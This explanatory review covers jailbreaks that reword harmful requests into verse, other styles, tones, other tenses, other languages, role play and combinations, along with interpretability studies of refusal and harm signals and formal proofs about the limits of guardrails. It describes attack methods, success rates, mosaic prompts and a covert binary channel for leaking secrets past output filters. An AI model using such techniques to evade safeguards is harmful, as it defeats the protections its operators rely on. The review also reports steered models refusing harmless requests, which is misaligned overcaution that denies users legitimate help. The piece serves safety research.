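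In the group's widest test, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote AILuminate requests in five styles other than verse, including bureaucratic language and theological debate. Across 31 models, the plain requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones between 36.83% and 64.68%, depending on the style. Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers to 15.6% of the rewritten requests, GPT-5.4 to 30.2% and Gemini 3 Flash to 81.0%. Developers have since released newer models, but these results show that the weakness persisted beyond the models in the verse study.

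These experiments do not isolate the effect of style, because every rewritten request also gave the model an intellectual task, such as interpreting a text. Competing objectives may therefore explain as much of the result as mismatched generalisation. The judges also had instructions to mark an answer unsafe whenever they were uncertain. This could have widened the gap in unsafe answers between rewritten and plain requests, since a long interpretation of an obscure text is harder to judge than the flat refusal that a plain request mostly draws.

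So far there is no equivalent test in Portuguese. Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, comments on the verse study and proposes a test but reports no experiment. He objects that Bisconti and colleagues treat verse as a single thing, without varying metre or rhyme, and that outsiders cannot replicate the work while the poems stay secret. His test would compare lines of seven to twelve syllables and take into account where the stresses fall. He also asks whether Brazilian forms such as *cordel*, *repente* and rap would lead models further from the prose on which they learned to refuse.

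Queiroz suspects that experimental prose like James Joyce's might work better than verse, because line breaks make a poem easy to recognise. Galisai and colleagues came closest to testing this when they used a stream-of-consciousness style. It was the least successful of their five styles, at 36.83%, but they did not compare it with verse.

### Persuasion and tone

A user can give the model a reason to grant a request instead of disguising it. Zeng and colleagues studied this approach in 2024 in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. This line of work uses techniques familiar from human argument, such as offering a rational justification, stressing how serious a situation is, or appealing to empathy. The study is now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models of that period, and Sorokoletova and colleagues list persuasion among the common jailbreak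 patterns that models now learn to refuse.

A more recent experiment looked at emotional tone, which is narrower than argument. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote 512 harmful prompts in eleven tones, such as fearful, curious, polite and threatening, and tried them on 16 models, most of them small or medium-sized open models. GPT-4.1 wrote the more natural versions and also judged the answers.

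On requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the success rate for Llama 3.3 70B rose from 10.5% with the original wording to 63.0% with the natural rewrites. For GPT-4o mini, it rose from 9.0% to 28.0%. These increases are large, but the figures appear to count a request as a success if any of the eleven tones worked.

Single tones had much smaller effects. With the original wording, the HarmBench requests succeeded about 10% of the time on average across the 16 models. Curiosity raised this the most, to 13.8%, followed by fear at 13.2%. Threats reduced it to 2.8%, and a passive-aggressive tone to 2.3%. If both sets of figures cover the same answers, then no single tone raised the success rate much, hostile tones lowered it, and most of the rise came from having eleven tries. A single past-tense rewording had raised the success rate far more against GPT-4o.

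Rewording can raise refusals by much more than that. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* tested eight models on requests for help with research fraud and similar misconduct, in both original and altered versions. Turning a request to do something into a question about whether it is acceptable raised refusals from 52% to 88%. This rewording partly changed the request itself, because the new question asks for a verdict instead of help. Still, the result shows that the models did not treat every indirect approach more leniently than a direct one.

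### Translation

Translation changes every word of a request but mostly preserves its meaning. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach showed that harmful requests could get past GPT-4 in languages with little training text. Mismatched generalisation would predict this if the model could use a language but had seen hardly any refusals in it. GPT-4 is long out of date, so this result too is historical.

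Andriushchenko and Flammarion are more hopeful about other languages. Citing 2024 work by other researchers, they write that the usual training methods tend to carry refusals over to other languages, and they find it all the more curious that refusals did not carry over to another tense of the same language. The two positions are compatible, because training mostly in English could protect a model in French, which it handles well, and still leave gaps in a language it handles poorly. If so, carry-over would depend on how well the model handles each language, and a developer could not assume it for all of them.

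The Hausa half of the tests by Said and Sani provides a later check, since Hausa is a major West African language with much less text online than English. They published combined rates for the two languages, from which the Hausa rates follow by subtraction. Averaged over their three models, the rates of harmful answers were roughly as follows:

| Tense | English (%) | Hausa (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 57 | 63 |
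| Past | 87 | 82 |
| Future | 46 | 40 |

The models were slightly less safe in Hausa than in English in the present tense and slightly safer in the other two tenses. Switching from present to past made a much larger difference than switching languages, which fits the contrast that Andriushchenko and Flammarion drew. But this result only weakly supports the claim that refusals carry over between languages. The models answered more than half of the plain English requests, so there was no consistent pattern of refusal in English to carry over to Hausa. A better test would start from requests that a model almost always refuses in English.

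The verse study's hand-written poems were in English and Italian, but Bisconti and colleagues do not report separate results for each language, so the study does not help here. Queiroz asks whether models refuse less reliably in Portuguese because their safety training includes fewer Portuguese examples, which also remains an open question.

### Combined techniques

An attacker can combine these methods. Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that combinations worked better than most single methods. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* describes a similar test on gpt-oss-20b, with three well-known framing techniques and 70 harmful prompts in seven categories. One technique alone had a success rate of 14.3%, and all three together reached 71.4%.

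Techniques that mostly fail alone may therefore succeed together, and a developer who tests each known technique separately could miss this. But the evidence is thin. The two rates are exactly one seventh and five sevenths, and the table behind them counts the categories in which the attack succeeded, so they may be shares of categories rather than of the 70 prompts. One pair of techniques did as well as all three. The researchers tested only one of the three alone, so they did not establish that the model would have blocked the other two.

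## What studies of model internals show about why wording matters

The experiments with tense, verse and tone compare a model's input with its output, so they can't show whether a model that answers a harmful request written as a poem missed the harm or detected it and answered anyway. To find out, researchers examine the numbers a model computes between reading a request and answering it. This requires full access to the model, so they use open models that anyone can download, most of them fairly small. Commercial assistants may work differently inside.

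### Reading a model's activity

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each layer revises these lists, and the model uses the final lists to choose the next token. Patterns across a whole list often carry meaning, though a single number rarely means much by itself.

Suppose the book club's developer records the activations at the last token of 100 questions about endings and 100 questions about other things. She averages each set and subtracts one average from the other:

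direction = average for questions about endings − average for other questions

The result is another list of numbers, which acts as an arrow pointing from ordinary questions towards questions about endings. She can now measure how far along the arrow any new request lies. If the request for the heroine's letter scores as high as the plain question, the model's internal state reflects something the two have in common.

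The score could mislead the developer. If the questions about endings all happened to be short, for example, the direction might track length. Researchers therefore also change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes. The developer could add the direction while the model reads "What time does the meeting start?" If the assistant then declines to answer, the direction influences refusal rather than just correlating with it. However, adding the direction may change the activations more than any ordinary text would.

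### From one refusal direction to several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models. For each model, they compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions and chose the direction with the strongest effect on refusal. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. Arditi and colleagues also found that nonsense strings added to a request interfere with this direction.

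Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found groups of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, requests with missing information and tasks the model cannot do. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly different.

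Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The models refused both harmful and harmless requests more often, and the choice of direction mainly changed how they phrased the refusal. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of features shared by all kinds of refusal. Suppressing the safety direction still left refusal rates of roughly 30–50% on requests that the model declined for reasons other than safety, so the overlap is only partial. A shared core might help explain why one kind of rewording works on subjects as different as fraud and malware, but the study did not test rewordings.

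### Harm and refusal as separate signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a signal for harmfulness that is separate from the signal for refusal. They took readings at the last token of the user's request and again slightly later, after the fixed markers that the software adds to show that the user's turn has ended. If refusal had been the only signal, a jailbreak that lowered it would have looked the same as one that made the request seem harmless.

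The researchers studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At the first point, harmful requests that a model answered had activations similar to those of harmful requests it refused. At the second point, their activations resembled those of harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that a model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. The activations at the first point therefore seem to reflect mainly whether a request is harmful, and those at the second mainly whether the model will refuse it.

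To check this, Zhao and colleagues used a task in which harm and refusal call for opposite replies. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal sounds. Adding the harm direction moved the models towards "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". If the two directions had represented the same thing, they should have pushed the answer the same way.

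A model can therefore register harm in a reworded request and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harm reading alone, so it missed a harmful request only when the model's harm reading was on the harmless side. The table gives the percentage the detector missed among harmful requests that had got past each model's refusals. The rest are requests that the model registered as harmful but still answered.

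| Model | Persuasion | Jailbreak template | Nonsense string | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 25.0 | 46.5 | 0.0 | 45.4 |

Persuasion, the only one of these attacks that rewords the request itself, produced both kinds of failure. On Llama 3, about a third of the successful persuasive requests registered as harmless, while the rest registered as harmful and still got through. When a template placed the original request inside a prepared text, the request nearly always still registered as harmful on the two Llama models, but not on Qwen2. The percentages depend on the detector's cut-off between harmful and harmless, which Zhao and colleagues say may not be the best one. They also counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an acceptance, so some of the "successes" may have been useless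 to an attacker.

A high harm reading may also reflect a request's alarming words more than its harmfulness. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a 2026 study of a different kind of attack, reports separating harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in its tests, but it does not claim to offer a detector that works on requests from every source.

### Readings taken during role play and rewriting

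Role play is a useful test because the harmful request can remain explicit. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, placed requests inside four prepared settings, including an analysis of a historical case. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Across the models and benchmarks, role play cut refusal rates from a range of 41.0–99.4% to a range of 0–10.4%.

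They then measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests survived the role play. If **r** is the average difference in activations without role play, and **d** the same difference with it, the score is

score = (**d** · **r**) / (**r** · **r**)

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A score of 1 means that the original difference survives at full strength, and 0 means that nothing is left of it in that direction.

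In the later layers of three of the models, requests that they no longer refused scored 0.75–0.80 at the request itself but only 0.09–0.14 just before the answer. The signal of harm was still strong at the request, but little of it remained when the answer began. Requests that the models still refused scored 0.26–0.30 just before the answer, which is higher but still far below 1, so a weak signal there does not always mean that the model will answer.

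Chowdhury and colleagues also edited the activations just before the answer, and under some settings this restored refusals to all the requests. The result shows that activity at that point affects whether a model refuses. It is weaker evidence that the edit repaired a broken link between harm and refusal, because the researchers had derived the edit from the same requests. In later tests on new requests, related edits also raised the refusal rate for harmless ones, by 33.5 percentage points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma. The edits may have pushed the models towards refusing everything, as Arditi and colleagues had already done.

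Role play also leaves the original words of the request in place, so it is not very surprising that the harm reading there survives, whereas a poem or a question about the past replaces those words. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, comes closer to testing requests whose words have been replaced. It compared three attacks on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One told the model to play an unrestricted character, one used a second language model to rewrite the request, and one disguised the request as computer code.

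The character attack lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact, in line with the role-play results. Rewriting lowered the harm signal while the refusal signal stayed active, and the code disguise lowered both. The rewriting result supports the idea that a change of wording can hide the harm from the model. It also shows that an active refusal signal does not guarantee a refusal, since the model still answered these requests.

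The harm signal returned once the models began to answer, too late to stop them from answering. Over the first 32 tokens, the signal for answers to the rewritten requests was much like the signal for other harmful answers. Chua and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising the harm while writing. However, they derived this second harm direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it may only reflect the content of the answer. The signal could appear even if the model did not connect it to the request.

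### Shortcuts learned from training data

In each of three studies from 2026, a model learned to rely on something that usually accompanied harm or safety in its training data, which might explain a loose connection between harm and refusal.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied what else a model learns when it learns to refuse. They removed the harmful part of harmful training requests, leaving innocent ones such as a request for steps to retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.63% of these innocent requests. After training on harmful requests and refusals alone, it refused all of them. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71.37% of them.

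The researchers then reworded the innocent requests in three steps, each further from the original. In the model that had also trained on harmless examples, refusals fell from 71.37% to 70.56%, 64.26% and 45.38%. This resembles a rephrasing attack in that refusals fell as the wording moved away from the training examples, but these requests were harmless. The last step also dropped details such as the filing cabinet, so the drop is not purely an effect of wording. Xue and colleagues found the same pattern in the activations, where harmless requests that the model refused lay closer to these leftovers than those it answered.

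If a refusal depends partly on harmless phrases such as "explain the steps", asking instead how people did something in the past removes that part of the refusal. The study did not test this on harmful requests.

Refusals can be just as formulaic. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that Llama 3 8B began half its replies to 1,000 harmful requests with the same phrase. For 1,000 ordinary requests, the most common opening appeared in about 1% of replies. They then trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, with a fixed sentence about something unrelated, or with an explanation written for each request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, and also produced them for harmful requests outside the training set.

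This shows that a model can learn a refusal as one stock output, much as it would learn any other sentence. It does not show that the model ignores the request's subject, because the training also included ordinary requests and the model had to tell the two apart. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the refusals survived further training. After safety training with stock refusals, Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 23.9% of test requests, and further training on ordinary material raised this to 86.5%. With tailored explanations, the rate was lower at both stages but still rose from 10.5% to 70.1%, so most of the protection was lost. The experiment did not test whether tailored explanations also hold up against reworded requests.

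Guard classifiers have a related weakness. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) examined the data behind several guards that check a model's answers. In one widely used dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labeled "unharmful". A guard trained on this data could learn to treat anything that sounds like a refusal as safe. It would then pass an answer that is worded as a refusal but still reveals the information it claims to withhold.

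Feng and colleagues tested this on nine guards by adding a refusal sentence to harmful answers and leaving the rest unchanged. WildGuard-7B, which was trained on that dataset, correctly labeled only 67.4% of the 282 harmful answers before the change. When one of three refusal sentences was placed at the start, it switched its verdict from harmful to safe on 37.7% of the 282 answers for at least one of the sentences, which is more than half of those it had labeled correctly. Neutral sentences changed the verdict on only 0.7%. A fragment of a refusal had less effect than a full apology, which suggests that the guard was reacting to refusal wording and not just to any added text.

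Two guards were trained on data with more varied safe answers, including explanations and offers of other help. Adding refusal sentences changed their verdicts on about 5% of the harmful answers, close to the rates for neutral sentences. This fits the idea that the training data caused the shortcut, though the guards also differed in other ways. The researchers added the refusal sentences themselves, so the results do not show how often a rephrasing attack would produce an answer that mixes refusal with harmful content.

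### Three explanations compared

The book club's assistant might write the heroine's letter for at least three reasons. It may not connect the funeral with the ending. It may detect that the letter gives the ending away, but have learned to decline only when someone asks for the ending outright. Or it may treat the letter as a legitimate writing exercise, even though it touches on the ending. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a harmful request.

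| Explanation | Harm signal at the request | Refusal signal before the answer | Answer if asked whether the request could cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not recognise the harm | Low | Low | No |
| It recognises the harm but does not act on it | High | Low | Yes |
| It judges the new wording acceptable | High or low | Low | Depends on the apparent purpose |

The readings by Zhao and colleagues and by Chua and colleagues can separate the first explanation from the second, and they suggest that both occur. Role play mostly fits the second, while persuasion is a mixture. When another model rewrites the request, the harm signal fits the first explanation, but the refusal signal is active, which fits none of the three.

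Neither study can isolate the third explanation. A low harm signal could mean that the model missed the harm, or that it judged the new request innocent, rightly or wrongly. A high signal could come from the dangerous topic alone, even if the model treats the purpose as acceptable. The best evidence for the third explanation comes instead from o1's reasoning summaries, in which Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the model note a possible harm and then treat the request as historical.

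A better test would keep the request fixed and change only its apparent purpose. Chowdhury and colleagues did something similar when they added the parts of a role-play prompt separately. Averaged over the four models, adding a fictional or professional setting to instructions about the task and output raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points. Adding the instructions to the setting raised it by 53.7 points. Each part had less effect without the other, so both the acceptable-sounding purpose and the instructions contributed, which is closer to the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023.

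None of these studies took both readings for past-tense questions or for poems. In January 2026, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* still proposed a research agenda for finding the internal mechanism behind literary attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conjecture that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but differently in different tenses, so refusals learned in the present tense would carry over to French more easily than to the past tense. They did not examine any model's activations to test this.

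The conjecture about distinct representations might explain why refusals weaken outside the present tense, but it doesn't explain why past-tense questions succeeded more often than future-tense ones. Comparing the harm reading for matched present, past and future questions would directly test where that difference arises. If the reading fell for the past tense and much less for the future, the model would be either failing to detect the harm in past-tense questions or classifying them as harmless. If it stayed high for both, the cause would have to lie between detecting the harm and refusing.

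## Can every attack be foreseen? Arguments and proofs

A developer who tries to foresee and block every attack, without knowing why rewordings work, has a very large number of combinations to test. Suppose a red team has catalogued 60 jailbreak techniques, such as changing the tense, writing in verse or setting up a role play. These form 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs and 60 × 59 × 58 / 6 = 34,220 triples. Trying every triple on 100 requests, with 20 attempts at each, would produce more than 68 million answers to judge, over 1,000 times as many as Bisconti and colleagues collected for their verse study. This count also ignores the endless ways to word each technique. A 61st technique would add 60 more pairs and 1,770 more triples.

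Techniques that mostly fail alone may work together, as the small test on gpt-oss-20b suggested. There are too many combinations to test and block one by one, but the count overstates the defender's task. Many combinations make no sense or duplicate each other, and one good safeguard can stop thousands of them at once. If the book club had a guard classifier that reliably recognised the novel's ending in any answer, it could block the ending however a member asked for it.

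### Why a list of past attacks misleads

A catalogue of past attacks is also a poor sample of the attacks to come. It includes only techniques that someone thought of, found to work and reported. People who profit from a jailbreak have good reason not to report it. Researchers test mostly in English, reuse the same benchmarks and often use one language model to write all the rewordings, so their catalogues tend to share the same gaps. An attack that fails on today's models may never enter the catalogue, though it might work on next year's models.

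Attackers also react to the defence. Suppose 45 of the 60 techniques are kinds of role play, and a patch stops all 45 but none of the other 15. The safeguard now blocks 75% of the catalogue. But an attacker who hears that role play has stopped working will turn to the other 15, so the 75% doesn't predict how often the next attack will fail.

### Listing what is bad or what is safe

People in computer security argued about this long before chatbots. Ranum (2005), in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, criticized "enumerating badness", or listing known threats and blocking them. An antivirus package of the time listed more than 75,000 viruses, while he had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer. He thought it absurd to track all those viruses when he could list the 30 programs and let nothing else run.

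Ranum criticized "penetrate and patch" just as strongly. This was his name for the practice in which testers attack a system, fix the hole they find and start again. If this worked, he argued, Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser would have run out of security bugs after ten years of fixes. He preferred software designed in compartments from the start, and named two mail programs that had few bugs as a result.

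He proposed forbidding everything by default and permitting only what is known to be safe. On one online banking project, he persuaded the client to let through only web addresses that matched a complete list of correct ones, and to send everything else to a locked-down server. He reports that the site held up well. This is one anecdote in a polemical essay, with no comparison site, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it, because the bank could list every address its customers needed without having to predict every address an attacker might invent, which nobody could do.

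Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, trace the principle to a 1965 suggestion and explain it by what happens when a designer makes a mistake. If a system grants access only by explicit permission, a mistake usually locks out somebody who should get in, and that person complains. Mistakes may go unnoticed in a system that grants access unless a rule forbids it, because they usually let in somebody who should stay out. Saltzer and Schroeder also point out that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so to prove that a system meets it, a designer would have to show that she had anticipated every possible threat.

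A general assistant can't easily work this way because its harmless requests are as varied as its harmful ones. A member of the book club might ask for a limerick about the heroine's hat, which no developer would have put on a list. If the list contains exact wordings, the assistant loses most of its usefulness. If it contains meanings, such as "questions about characters", a model must decide whether each new request belongs, and a member can try to mislead that model by rewording a request.

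A narrow product can more easily limit its answers to a fixed list. The club could write twelve answers about meeting times, the next book and the author's life, and use a language model only to choose among them. A clever rewording might get the wrong answer, but none of the twelve contains the ending. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) describe a stricter version in which the provider approves all inputs and outputs beforehand, so the model works like a large lookup table. They concede that this makes the model less useful, and that checking every combination of approved inputs and outputs could be impractical.

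### Vassilev's proof

Several researchers have tried to settle the question mathematically. In June 2026, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* had published it in May. The preprint, Vassilev (2025), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement. The argument has five steps:

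1. A policy marks some prompts as unacceptable, and the system blocks them. Call the set of these prompts Γ.
2. Γ is infinite if prompts can have any length. If it had a longest member, a user could put a harmless sentence in front of it and get a longer one.
3. Choose a large number *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, it contains some prompt *x* that none of them outputs. The statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits" is therefore true.
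4. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of such a statement. A search program could then go through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, which is only 20 bits when *n* is a million. For large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
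5. A program shorter than *n* bits would then have output a prompt that only longer programs can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify a statement of this kind, although infinitely many are true.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from these steps. The statement the checker cannot verify is about the length of the programs that output *x*, not about whether *x* is harmful or gets past the guardrails. And *x* comes from Γ, which by definition contains only prompts that the system blocks.

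A jailbreak needs a prompt that the policy forbids and the guardrails let through, but Vassilev's proof treats what the policy forbids and what the system blocks as the same set. As a result, the proof also applies to a system that refuses everything, which nobody can jailbreak. That system's Γ contains every prompt, so all five steps hold, and Vassilev makes no assumption about usefulness that would exclude it.

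A second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a perfect filter could in principle be a huge table with the right verdict for each one. Vassilev observes that there are not enough resources on Earth to test them all. That is a good reason to expect gaps, but it shows only that testing every prompt is impractical. The proof is also weak in one case, where the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker cannot prove the statement, but the theorem also requires the statement to be true.

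Proofs about finite rules can apply to a trained classifier even though nobody wrote its rules down. Once trained, it is a program with a fixed list of numbers, and Vassilev explicitly includes classifiers among the guardrails. However, a finite program can sort infinitely many prompts correctly, as a filter that blocks every prompt containing a digit does. The theorem also limits what a checker can prove, and a classifier gives a verdict without proving anything, so it could be right about a prompt even if no proof existed.

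Vassilev's informal argument is more persuasive. Someone who asks how people break the encryption that banks use may want history, an academic discussion or instructions for an attack. The text alone may not show which, and when it doesn't, no filter can identify the person's intention.

### A proof that states its demand for usefulness

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) avoids the problem of the system that refuses everything. It considers programs that an AI assistant writes and a gatekeeper must approve before they run. One rule forbids programs from ever performing a certain operation. A program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden operation if it finds one. This program is safe only if no such number exists. Mathematicians have believed for centuries that none exists (Goldbach's conjecture),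 but nobody has proved it.

A monitor that watches programs run will eventually catch every program that breaks the rule. But no set of rules whose approvals a machine can check will approve every safe program and no unsafe one. The requirement to approve every safe program is the theorem's premise about usefulness. Without it, the theorem does not rule out a set of rules that blocks every unsafe program but also rejects some safe ones or, trivially, rejects all programs.

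Pérez-Acle also shows that a checkable list can still contain every program the gatekeeper must allow and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit any other program. This is close to the rule of permitting only what is known to be safe. A time limit makes every rule checkable, but a checker that is always right must use nearly the whole limit on some programs. These are worst cases, and in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty was not typical and came from programs built to exploit it.

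The result does not apply directly to rephrasing attacks, because whether an answer gives harmful help depends partly on the judge, while a program either performs a given operation or does not.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask what happens if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved source of text, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

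P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. Every sentence has a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

A prompt changes the weights. If it contains text that the bad source would be much more likely to produce, the model's continuation will draw more heavily on that source. The key assumption is that the two sources stay distinguishable however long the text becomes. The number β measures by how much, and each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies its odds by a factor of roughly e^β. The bad source must also stay bad after any prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. Under these assumptions, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score to within ε of γ or below it, with a length in sentences of

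(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Suppose the book-club assistant starts with a one-in-a-million weight on a source that gives away endings, and β is 2. Each suitable sentence multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so seven sentences bring them to about even. If training makes the weight a thousand times smaller, eleven sentences are enough.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat. As a stand-in for the bad source, they trained a copy of the model to behave disagreeably, then fed text from it to the original. They estimated that about three sentences would be needed, and the original began to answer disagreeably after a prompt of roughly that length. They found similar results for anti-immigration views. Neither behaviour requires the model to reveal dangerous knowledge, so the test provides little evidence about requests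 for technical help.

The theorem assumes that α > 0, so it does not apply to a model that always refuses, which has no bad source and therefore an α of 0. A positive α is plausible for a model trained on a vast amount of internet text. The theorem also assumes that the two sources stay distinguishable, and the formula no longer holds if they become alike as the text grows longer.

The theorem concerns a fixed model that users can influence only through text. It also covers a setup that draws several answers and keeps the best one, but this adds little protection. With β at 2, choosing from 100 answers makes the prompt an attacker needs only 2.3 sentences longer. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as text from the good source, so the attacker has to write more. A strict limit on prompt length could prevent the attack. The theorem does not cover a separate guard classifier that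 blocks answers.

These prompts are closer to role play than to past-tense questions. Several sentences in the voice of a bad character could plausibly shift the weights as Wolf and colleagues describe. It is harder to see why one calm question about the past would be typical of a badly behaved source, so the theorem leaves the simplest rephrasing attacks largely unexplained.

The estimate of β was about five times smaller for the model before it was trained as an assistant. The researchers therefore conjecture that safety training may make a bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger with the right text.

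### Harmless parts of a harmful answer

Glukhov and colleagues study filters that classify a model's output by its meaning. Their central theorem has three premises. A forbidden text remains forbidden when encoded, provided the user can decode it. The model can apply any code the user describes. The filter receives only the output, with no information about which code the user has in mind.

For example, a member of the book club asks the assistant to reply "The meeting is at seven" if the husband dies and "The meeting is at eight" if he lives. The filter receives only an ordinary sentence about a meeting. Since any permitted sentence might be a code for a forbidden one, a filter that stops every such leak must block all outputs. According to the theorem, the set of permissible outputs is either empty or contains everything.

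The theorem allows a system that refuses everything, which is one of these two outcomes. The premise that the model must be useful rules it out. The standard is extreme, however, because it forbids any output that could conceivably be a coded message. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that checks the request as well as the output. Such a filter might detect the strange instruction about meeting times, though Glukhov and colleagues argue that an instruction can be a program whose result nobody can know without running it.

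In another attack, which they call a mosaic prompt, the user splits a harmful aim into harmless parts, asks for each part in a separate conversation and puts the answers together. A member might ask who inherits the house, who sits at the breakfast table in the last chapter and what colour the heroine wears. No single answer gives away the ending, but the three together may. Each request has a different and innocent aim, so the attack is more than a rewording, and a safeguard that checks one conversation at a time has nothing to detect.

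Mosaic prompts require more of the attacker, who has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. A model that can output the letters of the alphabet can in a sense supply any text, but only to someone who already knows what to spell. Glukhov and colleagues therefore say the practical risk needs to be assessed case by case.

In their worst case, two permitted outputs are enough. The user lets one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and asks for the secret one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a 100-character ending would take 800 questions. This works even against the club's assistant with twelve prepared answers, if the model that chooses them has access to the novel's text and follows members' instructions. To prevent this, the club could restrict the questions too, or have a simple program with no access to the book choose the answers. It could also check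 for members who ask about meeting times hundreds of times.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball and colleagues use cryptography to reach a related conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). Cryptographers assume that certain problems take too long to solve without a key, although nobody has proved it. The paper shows that, under standard assumptions of this kind, prompt filters and answer filters can face computational barriers they cannot overcome. Such a barrier also applies to a trained classifier if it must run in limited time.

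A filter that blocks every prompt needs almost no computation, so the barrier can matter only for filters that must also let useful prompts through. The result also applies to filters with "black-box" access, meaning access to the model's inputs and outputs but not the computation in between. A safeguard that reads the model's activations, such as the harm detector that Zhao and colleagues built, has information that these filters lack. Ball and colleagues similarly argue from their result that judgement cannot be separated from intelligence. Their proof does not show that ordinary rewordings, which a filter can read, are hard to catch.

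### The cost of finding an attack

Every password system has an input that opens it, but passwords are still useful because that input can take too long to find. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. It might be adequate against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer making a million guesses a second would try them all in half a second. With twelve letters, the same computer would need about 3,000 years.

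A theorem that some rewording will jailbreak a system doesn't show how hard that rewording is to find. It is equally true of a system where one rewording in two works and a system where one in a million does, though an attacker who tries rewordings at random needs two attempts on average for the first and a million for the second. The formal results differ in how much they add about the effort an attack takes. Vassilev stresses that his proof doesn't show how to construct an attack. Wolf and colleagues give a prompt length and a way to build the prompt, but the attacker needs a stand-in for the bad source.

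Real attackers learn from near misses and copy what worked elsewhere, so their guesses aren't random. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that designers often cannot calculate how much effort it takes to defeat a system when attackers get in by indirect means, such as finding a programming error. Designers of a language model have to estimate that effort from tests in which people try to get past its safeguards.

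Vassilev's practical advice aims to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. In NIST's announcement, he recommends that red teams search constantly for new adversarial prompts, that developers keep updating the guardrails against them, and that organisations limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Anyone who expects some attacks to remain undiscovered has reason to follow this advice, whether or not the disputed theorem holds.

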